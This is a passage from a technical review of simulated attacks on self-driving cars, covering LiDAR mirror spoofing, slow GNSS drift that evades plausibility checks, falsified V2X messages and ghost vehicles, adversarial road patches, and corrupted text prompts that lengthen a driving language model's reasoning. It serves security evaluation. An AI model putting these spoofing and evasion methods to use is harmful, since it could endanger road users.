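Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, measured how mirrors affect a real LiDAR before they simulated the attack. A LiDAR calculates distance from the time a pulse takes to return, and assumes that the pulse travelled in a straight line. If a mirror deflects the pulse onto a wall and back, the sensor records a false point behind the mirror, at the distance

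d = d(LiDAR to mirror) + d(mirror to wall)

If the mirror is 5 metres away and the wall is 3 metres from the mirror, the false point appears 8 metres away. A mirror can also hide an object by deflecting the pulses that would have hit it. In the outdoor tests, a traffic cone 4 metres ahead of the car vanished from the point cloud at all four mirror angles.

The researchers measured false objects by driving towards mirrors of three sizes at 8 km/h and comparing each scan with one recorded at the same spot without mirrors. They then fitted equations that use the mirror's distance, angle and area to predict whether false points appear, how many there are and where they lie. The equations accounted for about 98 percent of the variation in the points' sideways position, 92 percent in their distance and 85 percent in their number.

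In CARLA, the software reads the distance and angle to a simulated mirror at every step. It calculates the probability of a false object, then draws a random number to decide whether to add a cluster of points to the LiDAR scan. The software therefore injects the attack as sensor data, but bases its timing and shape on measurements.

Yahia and colleagues ran this attack on a car approaching a T-junction with another car behind it. The attacked car braked from over 25 km/h to a standstill in about a second, and the car behind hit it. All three mirror arrangements the researchers list, with roughly 200, 55 and 25 false points, led to a collision.

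The published equations do not reproduce these counts. With the coefficients in the paper's appendix, they give about 140, 85 and 3 points. This may be because the best distance for producing false points should depend on the mirror's angle, but the appendix gives only one value. Another team could not rebuild the simulated attack exactly from the paper alone.

Speed is a further difficulty. By the same coefficients, the largest mirror produces a false object over about 3 metres of travel. At ten scans per second, that is about 13 scans at 8 km/h but only 4 at 25 km/h. A detector that waits for several consistent scans might ignore the object at the higher speed.

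The researchers also tested a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system. With the largest mirror, Autoware identified the false object as a car with 74 percent confidence, and the vehicle stopped by itself. The mirror's angle affected where it stopped. These runs, at 8 km/h in dry weather, confirmed the unnecessary stop, but the collision depended on how the simulated car behind was programmed to react. The real car drove autonomously only towards false objects, so the study has no driving result for the hidden cone.

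### False positions

A driving system usually gets its approximate position from satellites, through GPS or similar systems known together as GNSS. The simplest attack adds a constant error b to the true position pₖ at each step k:

p′ₖ = pₖ + b

The platform that Anagnostopoulos and colleagues built draws this error at random from a plausible range. In a slow drift, the error grows from zero to a maximum Δ over N steps:

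p′ₖ = pₖ + (k/N)Δ

Suppose an attack shifts the car's reported GPS position 3 metres to the left, and the car receives ten positions a second. A constant error takes full effect at once, so the position jumps 3 metres sideways in a tenth of a second, which a simple plausibility check would reject. If the error instead builds up evenly over 30 seconds, it grows by only 1 centimetre per reading, far less than ordinary GPS noise. A car that steers by GPS alone will then move 3 metres to the right to compensate.

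An, Jang and Lee (2025), in *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on SVM-Based GPS Spoofing Detection Systems*, used CARLA to simulate slow drift in the GPS position, along with false noise that resembled normal GPS error. They report that the combination consistently forced the car out of its lane. Their controller relied on the falsified position to stay in the lane, so the result provides little evidence about cars that also use a camera to follow lane markings.

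The study's best-known figures, a fall in accuracy from 99.9 to 20.4 percent, measure a separate program meant to detect the attack, not the car's driving. An and colleagues trained that program to recognise whether the car was inside its lane, not whether someone was falsifying the signal. The two differ during a slow drift, when the attack begins well before the car crosses the line. The lowest accuracy also came from a shift of 50 metres, many times the width of a lane.

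Testers can also create false positions from recorded drives. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) describes one attack that freezes the reported position while the car drives straight on, and another that moves the reported position about 20 metres north while the car stands still. The researchers changed only the coordinates, so a model could detect the contradiction between the false position and the remaining data. In a closed-loop test, the false position might also change what the car does next.

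A tester who edits coordinates assumes that the attacker has already deceived the receiver. *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications* (2026) covers this earlier step with a test bench that exposes a real onboard V2X unit to genuine and counterfeit signals together. The counterfeit signals start synchronized with the genuine ones and slowly become stronger until the receiver follows them. The false position begins to move only after that. The study cites a classification that rates such an attack as highly unlikely, because of the knowledge and equipment it requires, but potentially very damaging.

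A car can check GPS against its LiDAR by matching each scan to a map or to earlier scans, but an attacker may be able to mislead that check too. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) used false laser returns to shift the position that a vehicle calculated from its scans, even in surroundings with many features to match. The paper's defence compares the result with the vehicle's inertial sensors, which measure its motion without any outside signal. A simulator that attacks positioning therefore needs to model all the sources the car compares, and it may overstate the danger if it leaves out the inertial sensors.

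### Changing what the planner receives

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) changed the information that the perception software passes to the planner and observed how the car drove. They left out the sensors and the attacker. They call the changes hallucinations, but the system contains no language model.

In their scenario, the car has to cross a one-way street on which five other cars have right of way and reach up to 54 km/h. The planner predicts when the junction will be free and adjusts the car's speed to arrive in a gap. The simulator supplies the true positions, and the software adds ordinary sensor error in every run. The researchers completed 8,695 runs with only this error and 9,661 that also had one of six distortions. All the runs were done on an ordinary laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory.

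| Distortion | What the planner receives | Odds of a collision relative to undistorted runs |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | One crossing car is missing | 5.20 |
| Blind region | All cars in a sector of 40 to 60 degrees are missing | 4.92 |
| Angular drift | Cars appear rotated by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.52 |
| Phantom | A car that does not exist | 2.23 |
| Delay | Positions are about 0.29 or 0.58 seconds old | 1.81 |
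| Linear drift | Distances to the junction are wrong by up to 100 percent | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

Across all distortions, the odds of a collision (runs with a collision divided by runs without one) were 3.09 times as high as in the undistorted runs. About 1 percent of the undistorted runs ended in a collision, so this corresponds to roughly 3 to 4 percent of the distorted runs.

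The effect of each distortion depended heavily on its details. Rotating the cars' positions by 25 degrees to the right raised the odds of a collision to 7.23 times the baseline, but rotating them to the left had no significant effect. Nascimento and colleagues suspect that this reflects the direction of the crossing traffic. A delay of 0.29 seconds also had no significant effect, but a delay of 0.58 seconds, in which a crossing car at 54 km/h travels almost 9 metres, tripled the odds. Collisions were rarer than in the undistorted runs when the distortion hid or duplicated the third crossing car. These results come from one junction, and the distortions could rank differently with another arrangement of traffic.

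The researchers also report that the smallest distance to another car fell from an average of 8.62 metres to 7.02 metres. The distortions cannot account for all of this. In half of the test conditions, the software decided once, at the start of each run, whether to apply a distortion. The probability was 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50 percent, so on average it did so in about 18 percent of these runs. Yet the average distance across all of them fell by 1.73 metres. If the remaining runs had matched the baseline, each distorted run would have had to lose

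1.73 m / 0.182 ≈ 9.5 m

which is more than the 8.62 metres available. Something else must have differed between the two sets of runs. The collision figures look more reliable, because the odds stayed close to the baseline at probabilities of 1 and 5 percent. Paired runs would show whether switching on the injection software changes the driving even when it distorts nothing.

This method is good at finding the errors that a planner handles worst, but it cannot show whether an attacker could cause them.

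### When the rest of the car overrules the model

*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether fooling a camera model is enough to change how a complete system drives. The researchers used three open-source systems, TCP, NEAT and Rails, from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition for driving software. For the main attacks, they left each system's code and settings unchanged and placed printed patterns in the simulated street.

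The researchers assume an attacker who knows the internal parameters of the image model but not the rest of the software. The attacker can put a patch on a road, sign or building, but cannot change it afterwards or alter GPS or LiDAR data. The researchers collected images by driving each system through the chosen location, then optimised patches to make the car either stop or leave its lane.

The stopping attack worked against all three systems, so none of them completed the route. The researchers repeated the test three times with TCP and got the same result each time. A patch of random noise did not stop TCP's car, nor did a patch optimised without accounting for differences in colour, light and camera resolution.

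CARLA's daylight washed out the patches so much that the researchers turned off its lighting effects for them. The patches therefore kept the same colours in sun and shade, unlike printed paper. The simulation reproduces the patches' changing size and angle better than their appearance in real light.

The steering attack initially failed everywhere because, according to the recorded data, the patches changed the systems' predictions but had too little effect on the steering. TCP and NEAT use the camera image to predict a series of points for the car to pass through, then calculate a steering direction from those points. On a straight road, the patch turned TCP's predicted direction to the left, as intended, but the steering command hardly changed. At a right-hand bend, patches weakened the predicted turn of both systems, but both cars still followed the bend.

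Two other parts of the software also affected how the car drove. Each system has a rule that makes the car ignore the predicted points and steer towards the next GPS target on the route if the two differ too much. A PID controller then converts the desired path into steering and throttle commands, based on the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. It can smooth out a brief or weak error.

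Wong and colleagues switched off the GPS rules to separate the two effects. TCP's car then left its lane when it met the patch, but NEAT's did not, probably because of its PID controller. The researchers next replaced the model's predicted direction with a constant false one. Both cars left their lanes only when the rules were off. NEAT's controller could therefore pass on a strong, lasting error, but the patch did not produce one.

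The GPS rules alone made steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30 percent of the locations in the simulated town. This protection depends on a correct GPS position. An attacker who could also falsify the position might be able to use the rules to steer the car, but the study did not test this combination. It also covered only two locations, and the systems it tested date from 2021 and 2022 and contain no language model.

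Other closed-loop tests found much more damage. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) attacked Transfuser and Interfuser, two CARLA driving systems that combine camera and LiDAR data. They blurred the camera images to imitate sound waves shaking the camera's stabiliser, added coloured strips to imitate electromagnetic interference, or inserted faint patterns that detectors mistake for objects. Constant blur lowered Transfuser's driving score from 100 to 0.13 and Interfuser's from 74 to 1.5, although the LiDAR data remained correct. Blurring only every eleventh frame, about twice a second, still cut Transfuser's score to 36.

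Milder attacks had erratic effects. Medium interference in every fourth frame left Transfuser's score at 100, but the same interference in every eleventh frame reduced it to 21.6. Interfuser sometimes scored 100 under attack, higher than its score without one. Its safety controller restricts its actions, which limited the damage from attacks but also made it stop unnecessarily and run out of time on the run without an attack. Sahu and colleagues used a single 1,130-metre route, and one red-light violation lowers a perfect score to 70. The ranking of the milder attacks may well be an artefact of this scoring, but the collapse under constant blur is too large to be explained that way.

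An attack's success against a component therefore doesn't reliably predict how much harm it will cause on the road. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work by Wang and colleagues in which a detector missed its targets more than 70 percent of the time without any effect on the complete driving system. An error can cause a collision only if it lasts long enough, involves an object that matters to the car's path, and isn't corrected by the tracker, planner or controller. For example, failing to detect a car in the next lane is harmless if the ego vehicle drives straight on.

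A component test can also understate the danger. In the experiment by Nascimento and colleagues, the longer delay made collisions more likely even though every car remained on the list. A detector scored on single images would have passed, because the score does not depend on when the detector's output reaches the planner.

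## Falsifying messages between vehicles

An attacker can falsify a V2X message without deceiving any sensor. The car's radio works correctly and delivers the attacker's message in a format the software expects. Whether the message changes how the car drives depends on the type of message, any checks the car makes and the software that acts on it.

### Four types of message

The most common type is the cooperative awareness message (CAM), which gives a vehicle's position, speed, heading and size. The European standards body ETSI sets the rules for CAMs in *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Facilities Layer; Cooperative Awareness Service; Release 2* (2026). A vehicle sends one to ten CAMs a second. Within these limits, it sends a new one once it has moved more than 4 metres, changed speed by more than 0.5 metres per second or turned by more than 4 degrees. A car approaching the junction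 at 10 metres per second therefore sends a CAM about every 0.4 seconds, unless the radio channel is congested. Receivers do not forward CAMs, so only vehicles within direct radio range get them. The North American equivalent is the Basic Safety Message (BSM).

A hazard message, or DENM, reports an event such as an accident or a car braking hard ahead.

In a collective perception message (CPM), a vehicle or roadside unit reports what its sensors have detected, including road users that have no radio. It can also describe the stretches of road its sensors cover, so a receiver can work out where the road is empty. The false report that the crossing road is clear would be a CPM. According to ETSI's *TS 103 324 V2.1.1* (2023), receivers may be able to identify manipulated data if enough independent, honest sources describe the same place, but at the junction the roadside unit is the only source.

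In the fourth type, a roadside unit reports the state of the traffic lights and when they will change, using fields defined in ETSI's *SPATEM PDU Descriptions*. All four types consist mainly of numbers and codes in fixed fields, whereas the vehicles in SafeCoop, a study of attacks on cooperative driving, exchange messages in natural language.

### What a signature proves

Vehicles sign their messages digitally so that receivers can reject forged or altered ones. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (C-ITS)* explains that Europe uses a public key infrastructure, a system of authorities that issue digital certificates. According to *V2X Wardriving*, a talk at the TROOPERS security conference, an enrolment authority first issues a long-term certificate that ties a vehicle or roadside unit to its cryptographic key. An authorisation authority then issues short-term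 tickets, which the vehicle uses to sign its messages.

A valid signature proves that a message came from someone with valid credentials and that nobody has changed it since, but not that its content is true. A car will still put valid signatures on false positions if its owner modifies the software to add 20 metres to every reported position, or if its GPS receiver is faulty.

Misbehaviour detection is the search for false content in correctly signed messages. A detector might check whether a sender's position jumps, whether its movement matches its reported speed, or whether its claimed position lies within radio range. An attacker can avoid such contradictions by inventing a ghost vehicle that moves smoothly and obeys the laws of physics. The survey *AI-Driven Intrusion Detection for Vehicular Networks* (Hassan, Din and Mohmand, 2026) cites experiments in which insiders were harder to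 detect because they had legitimate credentials and otherwise communicated normally.

### From recorded messages to live attacks

*VeReMi* (Van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl, 2018) gave researchers a public set of attacked messages on which to compare detectors, which they had previously lacked. It contains 225 simulations, each covering 100 seconds of traffic in Luxembourg. The simulations combine five attacks, three proportions of attackers and three traffic densities, with five repetitions of each combination. For each simulation, the dataset records every message that each vehicle received and, in a separate file, the true positions.

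All five attacks falsify the sender's position. In four of them, the attacker reports a fixed place, the true position shifted by a constant amount, a random place anywhere in the area, or a random place nearby. In the fifth, the attacker drives normally for a while and then pretends to have stopped. The constant shift is 250 metres along one axis and 150 along the other, which puts the reported car about 290 metres from its true position. Two simple checks, one on radio range and one on speed, caught different attacks, so van der Heijden and colleagues recommended combining detectors.

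*F2MD*, by Kamel, Ansari and colleagues, runs the detectors during the simulation and lets the user launch attacks while the traffic is moving. In their 2020 paper, *Simulation Framework for Misbehavior Detection in Vehicular Networks*, a vehicle that finds an anomaly in a message can report it to a central authority, which investigates and decides whether to revoke the sender's credentials. According to VeReMi's *Datasets*, F2MD also generated an extended VeReMi dataset with sensor errors and further attacks.

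*VASP* (Ansari, Petit and colleagues, 2023) added the software that uses the messages. One application warns of a car braking hard ahead, and another warns of a possible collision at a junction. Some of VASP's 68 attacks target these two applications. The attacker is an insider with valid credentials and can mix false messages with genuine ones, whereas attackers in VeReMi and F2MD falsify every message.

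In the junction application, a false speed report can make an unsafe crossing appear safe. Suppose the ego vehicle is 30 metres from the junction at 10 metres per second, and a crossing car is 45 metres away at 15 metres per second. Both will arrive in three seconds. If the crossing car reports a speed of 5 metres per second, the application calculates that the car will arrive in nine seconds, and the ego vehicle appears to have time to cross. Ansari and colleagues rate this attack as high risk. They rate a false report of a car standing in the junction as low risk, because approaching vehicles would mostly stop. They based both ratings on their own threat analysis, not on simulated crashes.

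Ansari and colleagues measured detection, and their detectors performed well against 37 of the 68 attacks, compared with 11 for F2MD's detectors and 2 for VeReMi's. The comparison is unfair to the older tools because Ansari and colleagues took the older results from publications. Van der Heijden and colleagues had tested VeReMi's detectors against only five attacks, so most of VeReMi's low ratings are probably for attacks that nobody had tested.

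*VeReMi NextGen* (Hermann, Remmers and colleagues, 2026) returns to recorded messages but makes them more varied. The dataset covers city streets and highways in and around Ingolstadt, with cautious, normal and aggressive drivers, and a fifth of the vehicles are attackers. It has 15 attacks, fewer than VASP, but six were designed for it, including false braking and reversed heading. Training and testing use separate areas, so a detector cannot score well by memorising particular streets.

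| Tool | Attacks | What the attacker falsifies | When the attack takes place |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeReMi (2018) | 5 | Position | During the simulation |
| F2MD (2020) | 20 | Position, speed, identity, timing and message rate | During the simulation |
| VASP (2023) | 68 | The same, plus acceleration, heading and vehicle size | During the simulation |
| VeReMi NextGen (2026) | 15 | Position, speed, acceleration, heading, identity, timing and message rate | After the simulation |

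### Why edited recordings cannot show a reaction

Hermann and colleagues run the simulation once without attacks, save the messages and then falsify some of them. This saves a lot of computing, since even 100 seconds of dense traffic took van der Heijden and colleagues a few hours to simulate. This method works for testing a detector, which only has to read the messages and identify the false ones.

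Only a closed-loop test can show whether a false message would cause a crash, because the vehicles in a recording can't react to it. Suppose a recorded message is edited to report that a car is braking hard. The car behind still drives on, because the message it received at the time was truthful. Its own later messages report that it kept its speed, and the next car's messages come from a driver who had no reason to slow down.

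A test must insert the attack during the simulation and include at least one vehicle that acts on the message. Van der Heijden and colleagues call their workflow "fundamentally non-interactive" and note that it cannot test a car that increases its safety distance after detecting an attack.

### From a false message to a speed command

Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, built a closed-loop test with 76 attack profiles grouped into nine suites. They cite an earlier closed-loop study by Zhang and colleagues, in which false collective perception messages could make a simulated car brake at a junction, but that study evaluated only six attacks.

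The new framework extends *VaN3Twin* (Pegurri, Gasco and colleagues, 2025), which added ray tracing to an existing V2X simulator to calculate how buildings and other vehicles block or scatter radio waves. Its results differed from field measurements 50 percent less than those of existing tools in the countryside and over 70 percent less in cities. Gaber and colleagues do not list ray tracing among their settings, so these figures may not apply to their experiment.

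A false message affects the traffic in six steps:

1. VaN3Twin reads each vehicle's true position and motion from SUMO and prepares its messages.
2. The attack software changes an attacker's CAM, sends extra ones or suppresses them. It can also create a hazard message about an event that never happened.
3. The network simulator ns-3 carries the message over a simulated radio channel to the vehicles in range.
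4. Three applications in the receiving vehicle examine the message. One follows the car ahead, one responds to emergency braking and one looks for collisions at junctions. Each can request a new speed.
5. If several applications make a request, the software gives priority to emergency braking, then to the junction, then to following. Between requests of equal priority, it picks the lower speed.
6. SUMO applies the chosen speed and moves the vehicle, whose next CAM reports the new motion.

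The software labels each attacked message and records the resulting speed commands, so a tester can trace a collision to a particular false report.

Gaber and colleagues ran this system on Luxembourg traffic supplied with F2MD. The simulation lasted 3,600 seconds, and 1,870 vehicles set off in the first 3,000. The researchers made 374 of these vehicles attackers and let 150 others react to messages. The remaining 1,346 drove by SUMO's ordinary rules. They ran the traffic once without attacks, once with each of the nine suites and once with all nine together. Every run used the same routes, attackers, reacting vehicles and random seeds.

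### What happened to the traffic

All 76 profiles worked as programmed. One silences the attacker, and the other 75 sent messages that reached other vehicles. The table shows how many of the 150 reacting vehicles received a speed command based on a false message, and how many collisions occurred among all vehicles.

| Suite | Profiles | Vehicles given such a command | Collisions | Attack-associated collisions |
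|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 | 66 | 0 |
| Position | 5 | 11 | 74 | 1 |
| Speed | 7 | 46 | 105 | 17 |
| Acceleration | 6 | 52 | 62 | 3 |
| Heading and rate of turn | 19 | 34 | 75 | 0 |
| Vehicle size | 18 | 49 | 66 | 0 |
| Replayed or outdated data | 3 | 58 | 61 | 0 |
| Flooding and message rate | 3 | 69 | 65 | 0 |
| False identities and ghost vehicles | 7 | 48 | 76 | 7 |
| Attacks on safety applications | 8 | 20 | 60 | 1 |
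| All nine suites | 76 | 42 | 66 | 7 |

Only the speed attacks clearly stand out. If collisions were independent events, two totals of this size would typically differ by chance by about

√(66 + 105) ≈ 13

and the difference here is 39. The totals for the other eight suites lie between 60 and 76, which is well within the range of chance. Collisions in traffic are not fully independent, because one crash can cause a queue and then another crash, so the true range is probably wider. Ansari and colleagues had judged attacks on position, speed and acceleration to be the riskiest. This experiment supports them on speed, but not clearly on the other two.

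Gaber and colleagues call a collision attack-associated if at least one of the cars was following a command based on a false message at the time. They stress that this does not prove the message caused the collision, since the car might have crashed anyway. The count can also be too low. If a misled car brakes and two cars behind it collide with each other, the collision is not counted unless one of those two was also following such a command. Of the 105 collisions under speed attacks, 17 were attack-associated. The other 88 exceed the 66 in the run without attacks, and the difference may reflect indirect effects, chance or both.

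Combining all nine suites produced 66 collisions, the same number as with no attack. The same 374 attackers had to cover every profile. If they were divided evenly, only about 34 would have falsified speed, compared with all 374 in the speed run, so the result doesn't mean that the attacks cancelled each other out.

The combined run did have 8.2 percent more near misses, with the time to collision falling below 1.5 seconds in 859 encounters, compared with 794. Gaber and colleagues conclude that collision totals alone can hide the effects of an attack. That is true in principle, but these numbers are weak evidence for it. The difference is 65 encounters, and by the same rough calculation as before, chance would typically produce a difference of about 41.

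The number of attacks is also a poor measure of the danger. Almost half of the 76 profiles falsify heading, rate of turn or vehicle size, and the two suites that contain them had no attack-associated collisions. Flooding roughly doubled the number of attacker messages, to 234,637, without increasing collisions. False emergency braking, one of the more obvious ways to cause a rear-end crash, was rarely a factor. The application that handles it supplied only five of the selected speed requests in the suite aimed at safety applications and two in the combined run.

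### How an honest message passes on the effect of a false one

In one sequence from the combined run, a stationary attacker sent a CAM falsely reporting that it was accelerating at 1.9 metres per second squared. An honest vehicle, A, received the message, requested a speed of 1.16 metres per second and began to move. Its next CAM truthfully reported that movement. Less than a second after the attacker's report, a second honest vehicle, B, received A's message, requested 2.79 metres per second and also set off. B acted only on A's messages during the sequence.

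Checking A's message could not have protected B, because the message was true. A detector would have had to stop the false report at A. If B had hit something, the collision would not have counted as attack-associated, because B was following a command based on a true message.

Such an effect can also spread without radio, because a driver in a queue who sees the car ahead move off will often do the same. The radio message lets the effect reach vehicles that cannot see A, but the paper does not report whether B could see A.

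### The conditions behind the crashes

Gaber and colleagues describe one collision in detail. A stationary car reported a speed of 46.19 metres per second (166 km/h). The application in the car behind responded by requesting 18 metres per second (65 km/h). The car accelerated from almost a standstill and hit the stationary car two seconds later at 6.57 metres per second. If it accelerated evenly, it covered about

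(0.57 + 6.57) / 2 × 1.99 ≈ 7.1 m

before the impact. A camera, a radar or a human driver would have noticed a stationary car 7 metres ahead.

SUMO would normally have prevented this crash too, because it limits each car to a speed at which it can avoid hitting the one in front. Gaber and colleagues switched off this check for reacting vehicles while an application controlled their speed. This was reasonable, since the check could have overruled the false message and hidden its effect. But with the check off and no simulated sensors in its place, the reacting car acts on whatever it receives. The collision counts therefore describe cars that have no independent way of sensing the road. The disabled check may also explain some of the 66 collisions in the run without attacks, where applications also controlled cars.

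The framework does not yet include misbehaviour detection. Simply comparing the stationary car's reported speed with its unchanging position would have exposed the contradiction.

Message security was also off. This matters little when an insider falsifies their own speed, because they could have signed the message anyway. It matters more for ghost vehicles and false identities, which would need additional valid certificates or tickets. Signatures make messages longer, so leaving them out may understate how quickly flooding fills the radio channel.

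The results come from one traffic scenario with one set of random seeds. Each run took three to four hours, which helps explain why none was repeated. Running the speed attacks and the attack-free traffic with ten different seeds would take roughly 60 to 80 hours of computing and would show how much the collision count varies by chance.

None of the 76 profiles falsifies a collective perception or signal timing message, so the framework does not yet cover a forged report that the crossing road is clear. The three receiving applications use fixed rules, and the framework includes no language model. A language model might identify 166 km/h as an impossible speed for a car waiting in a queue, or it might accept a report that a fixed rule would ignore. Gaber and colleagues designed the framework to support new receiving applications, so a tester could replace the junction rule with a language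 model and repeat the experiment.

### Language models that write the attack

In *Exploring Traffic Simulation and Cybersecurity Strategies Using Large Language Models*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used language models to write the test, not to drive the cars. Of their four language-model agents, the first wrote a traffic simulation in Python, the second an attack, the third a defence and the fourth an evaluation.

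Five cars drive along a 5-kilometre road and broadcast their position and speed to the cars behind. Each car measures the one directly ahead with its own sensors and relies on broadcasts for those further ahead. It calculates its acceleration with the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following other cars:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

Here a is the maximum acceleration, v the car's speed, v₀ its desired speed (120 km/h), s the gap to the other car and s* the desired gap. The car calculates an acceleration for every vehicle ahead and uses the lowest, so one false broadcast is enough to make it brake.

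In the attack, the first car reported a speed of zero and a position 500 metres behind its true one. The second car slowed only briefly, because it could measure the first car directly. The other three stopped about 20 seconds into the simulation and later drove on. The defence replaces the first car's broadcast with the average of that broadcast and the second car's measurements of itself.

| Run | Mean travel time |
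|---|---|
| No attack | 167.2 seconds |
| Attack | 184.2 seconds |
| Attack with defence | 178.1 seconds |

The attack added 17 seconds, or 10.2 percent, and the defence recovered about a third of the loss. Averaging cannot remove all of the error. If the second car is travelling at 33 metres per second and the first reports zero, the average is 16.5. Discarding the false report would probably work better, and the report would be easy to recognise because the first car reports zero speed while its reported position keeps changing.

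Some of the delay may come from the simulation code. The formula squares the gap, so a car that appears to be behind, with a negative gap, causes the same braking as one the same distance ahead. A real driving system would presumably check that the reported car was ahead before braking for it.

It is also unclear how much of the attack and defence the agents devised themselves. The shortened instructions in the paper already specify the target and the false values, although the researchers write that the attack agent chose both by reasoning. The instructions for the defence also specify averaging. The code for the simulation, attack and evaluation ran on the first attempt, while the defence code needed several rounds of correction.

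Gao and colleagues then applied the method to the Sioux network, a standard road network with many junctions. False travel times led cars onto congested roads, and a defence that rejected outliers partly reduced the delays, but the paper gives no figures for this test. It also does not report collisions or times to collision for either road layout, so the study measures delay but not danger. The researchers describe the scenario and the attack as simple, and suggest that future agents write configuration files for SUMO instead of building a simulator from scratch.

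## Testing the language model inside one vehicle

Gaber and colleagues exposed simulated cars to false messages, but those cars followed fixed rules, so the same message in the same situation always produced the same speed command. A language model used in place of those rules may answer differently each time, take a second or more to answer, and reply with a sentence that another program has to convert into steering commands. A tester has to separate these effects from the effect of the attack.

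### Where the model sits

| The model's task | What it produces | Inputs an attacker might reach | What happens to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing the scene | Text about road users and signs | Camera images | The planner may act on it, unless another sensor contradicts it |
| Predicting motion | Another car's future positions or intentions | Positions and speeds from sensors or V2X messages, written out as text | The planner makes room for a movement that never comes, or fails to make room for a real one |
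| Planning | A manoeuvre in words, such as "slow down" | Tool results, memory, spoken commands | Another program turns it into steering and braking |
| Producing the trajectory | Points to drive through, or control commands | Images, navigation commands, the standing instructions | It goes almost directly to the controller |

A tool result is the output of another program that the language model uses, such as a list of detected objects. Memory is a store of earlier drives. The software looks up the drives most similar to the current scene and adds them to the prompt, which is the text the model receives.

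The format of an input limits what an attacker can do with it. Some systems describe each road user in a fixed template with blanks for type, position and speed. A false V2X message can put wrong values in those blanks but cannot add a sentence. A system that also accepts free text, such as a spoken command, does not have this limit.

The model's position also determines how much software comes after it to correct its errors. In the CARLA Leaderboard study by Wong and colleagues, route rules and a controller cancelled steering attacks that had fooled the image model. A vision-language-action (VLA) model that outputs a trajectory still has a controller after it, but often no separate planner.

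### Turning sentences into steering

Many driving VLMs answer in sentences, whereas CARLA needs values for steering, throttle and brake. In *BENCH2ADVLM*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) added a second, general-purpose model that reads the driving model's answer and chooses the values. This second model, LLaMA-3-8B or LLaVA-1.5-13B, either wrote the values freely or picked them from a list. The team tested four driving models (DriveLM, Dolphins, EM-VLM4AD and OmniDrive) closed-loop on the 220 Bench2Drive routes and repeated each experiment ten times.

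All the combinations drove poorly, completing between 2.7 and 13.0 percent of the routes without a violation. The translating model often mattered more than the driving model. When the translator picked from a list, Dolphins succeeded on 10.0 percent of the routes with LLaMA but only 2.7 percent with LLaVA. With LLaMA and the same list, the four driving models differed by only 3 percentage points. An attack on a driving model in this set-up therefore tests both models, and either could cause a change in steering.

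Zhang and colleagues also generated a more dangerous version of each route. They prompted the driving model to describe the scene, predict what would happen and give its next action, then built the new scenario from its answers. In the paper's tables, the average driving score fell from 38.4 to 33.0, a drop of 14 percent, though the text gives 26.1 percent. These scenarios contain dangerous traffic but do not falsify the information the car receives.

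Like the SafeBench scenarios, these routes would be a poor basis for a cyberattack test, because every combination already fails on at least 87 percent of them. A better test would start with routes that the system completes reliably when it is not under attack.

### Settings that change the answer

Other researchers can repeat an attack only if the tester records what shaped the model's answers, including the exact model version and the full prompt. The version matters because a company that hosts a model online can replace it under the same name. The full prompt includes the standing instructions that a passenger never sees.

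A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and picks one. If it always picks the most probable token, repeated runs give nearly the same answer. If it draws tokens at random according to those probabilities, an answer that changed during an attack might have changed without the attack, so the tester has to repeat the unattacked run as well.

The image rate matters because a car at 85 km/h travels almost 12 metres between two images taken half a second apart. The number of earlier images or descriptions in the prompt also matters, because a model that receives only the latest one cannot detect that a stop sign has turned into a speed-limit sign.

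Finally, the test needs a fallback rule for when the model's answer is missing or unusable. The car might follow its last plan, brake, or switch to a conventional planner. By blocking the model's answers, an attacker can stop the car if the rule is to brake, or keep it moving if the rule is to follow the last plan. If the tester drops these cases, the results may leave out some of the most effective attacks.

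### Distance covered while the model thinks

The car in the earlier example is travelling at 10 metres per second, 20 metres from a stationary vehicle, and needs 10 metres to stop. It keeps its speed until the model's answer arrives.

| Response time | Distance before braking | Result in real time | Result if the simulator pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.042 seconds | 0.4 m | Stops 9.6 m short | Stops 10 m short |
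| 0.8 seconds | 8 m | Stops 2 m short | Stops 10 m short |
| 1.6 seconds | 16 m | Hits the vehicle at 7.7 m/s (28 km/h) | Stops 10 m short |

The 42 milliseconds are Lao Siji's typical response time. The longer times are assumptions for a model that writes out its reasoning first.

An attack could turn the second case into the third. Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) found in *ReasonBreak* that response time grew almost linearly with the length of the model's written reasoning, and that misspelled instructions could at least double that length. In a simulator that pauses while the model responds, the extra delay would not affect the driving.

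A test with real vehicles can hide the delay in the same way. Zhang and colleagues ran their driving models on two kinds of small wheeled robot on a miniature road. The robot moves for half a second, takes a new picture and sends it to a server, which works out the next movement. Depending on the driving model, the robots completed 30 to 86 percent of simple lane-following routes. These results are weak evidence about a real car, which would keep rolling while it waited for the server. The response time also depends on the computer, so a result from a data-centre server does not apply to the hardware in a car.

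### Misspelled instructions

Teymoorianfard and colleagues tested two versions of Alpamayo, NVIDIA's vision-language-action (VLA) model. Alpamayo receives camera images and a short text, writes a sentence of reasoning, such as "Slow down to keep distance to the lead vehicle", and outputs a trajectory. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo 1 on examples and added reinforcement learning for Alpamayo 1.5.

The researchers corrupted only the text and left the images unchanged. They changed capital letters, scrambled words and replaced characters, but kept the meaning recognisable. Their attacker can see the model's answers but not its internal parameters. They compare the corrupted text to errors from speech recognition and text processing. This comparison is somewhat generous, because the main experiments used a neutral instruction of the models' default length, 29 tokens, which a manufacturer could store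 in the car. Navigation commands seem more exposed, and corrupting them worked about as well against Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory.

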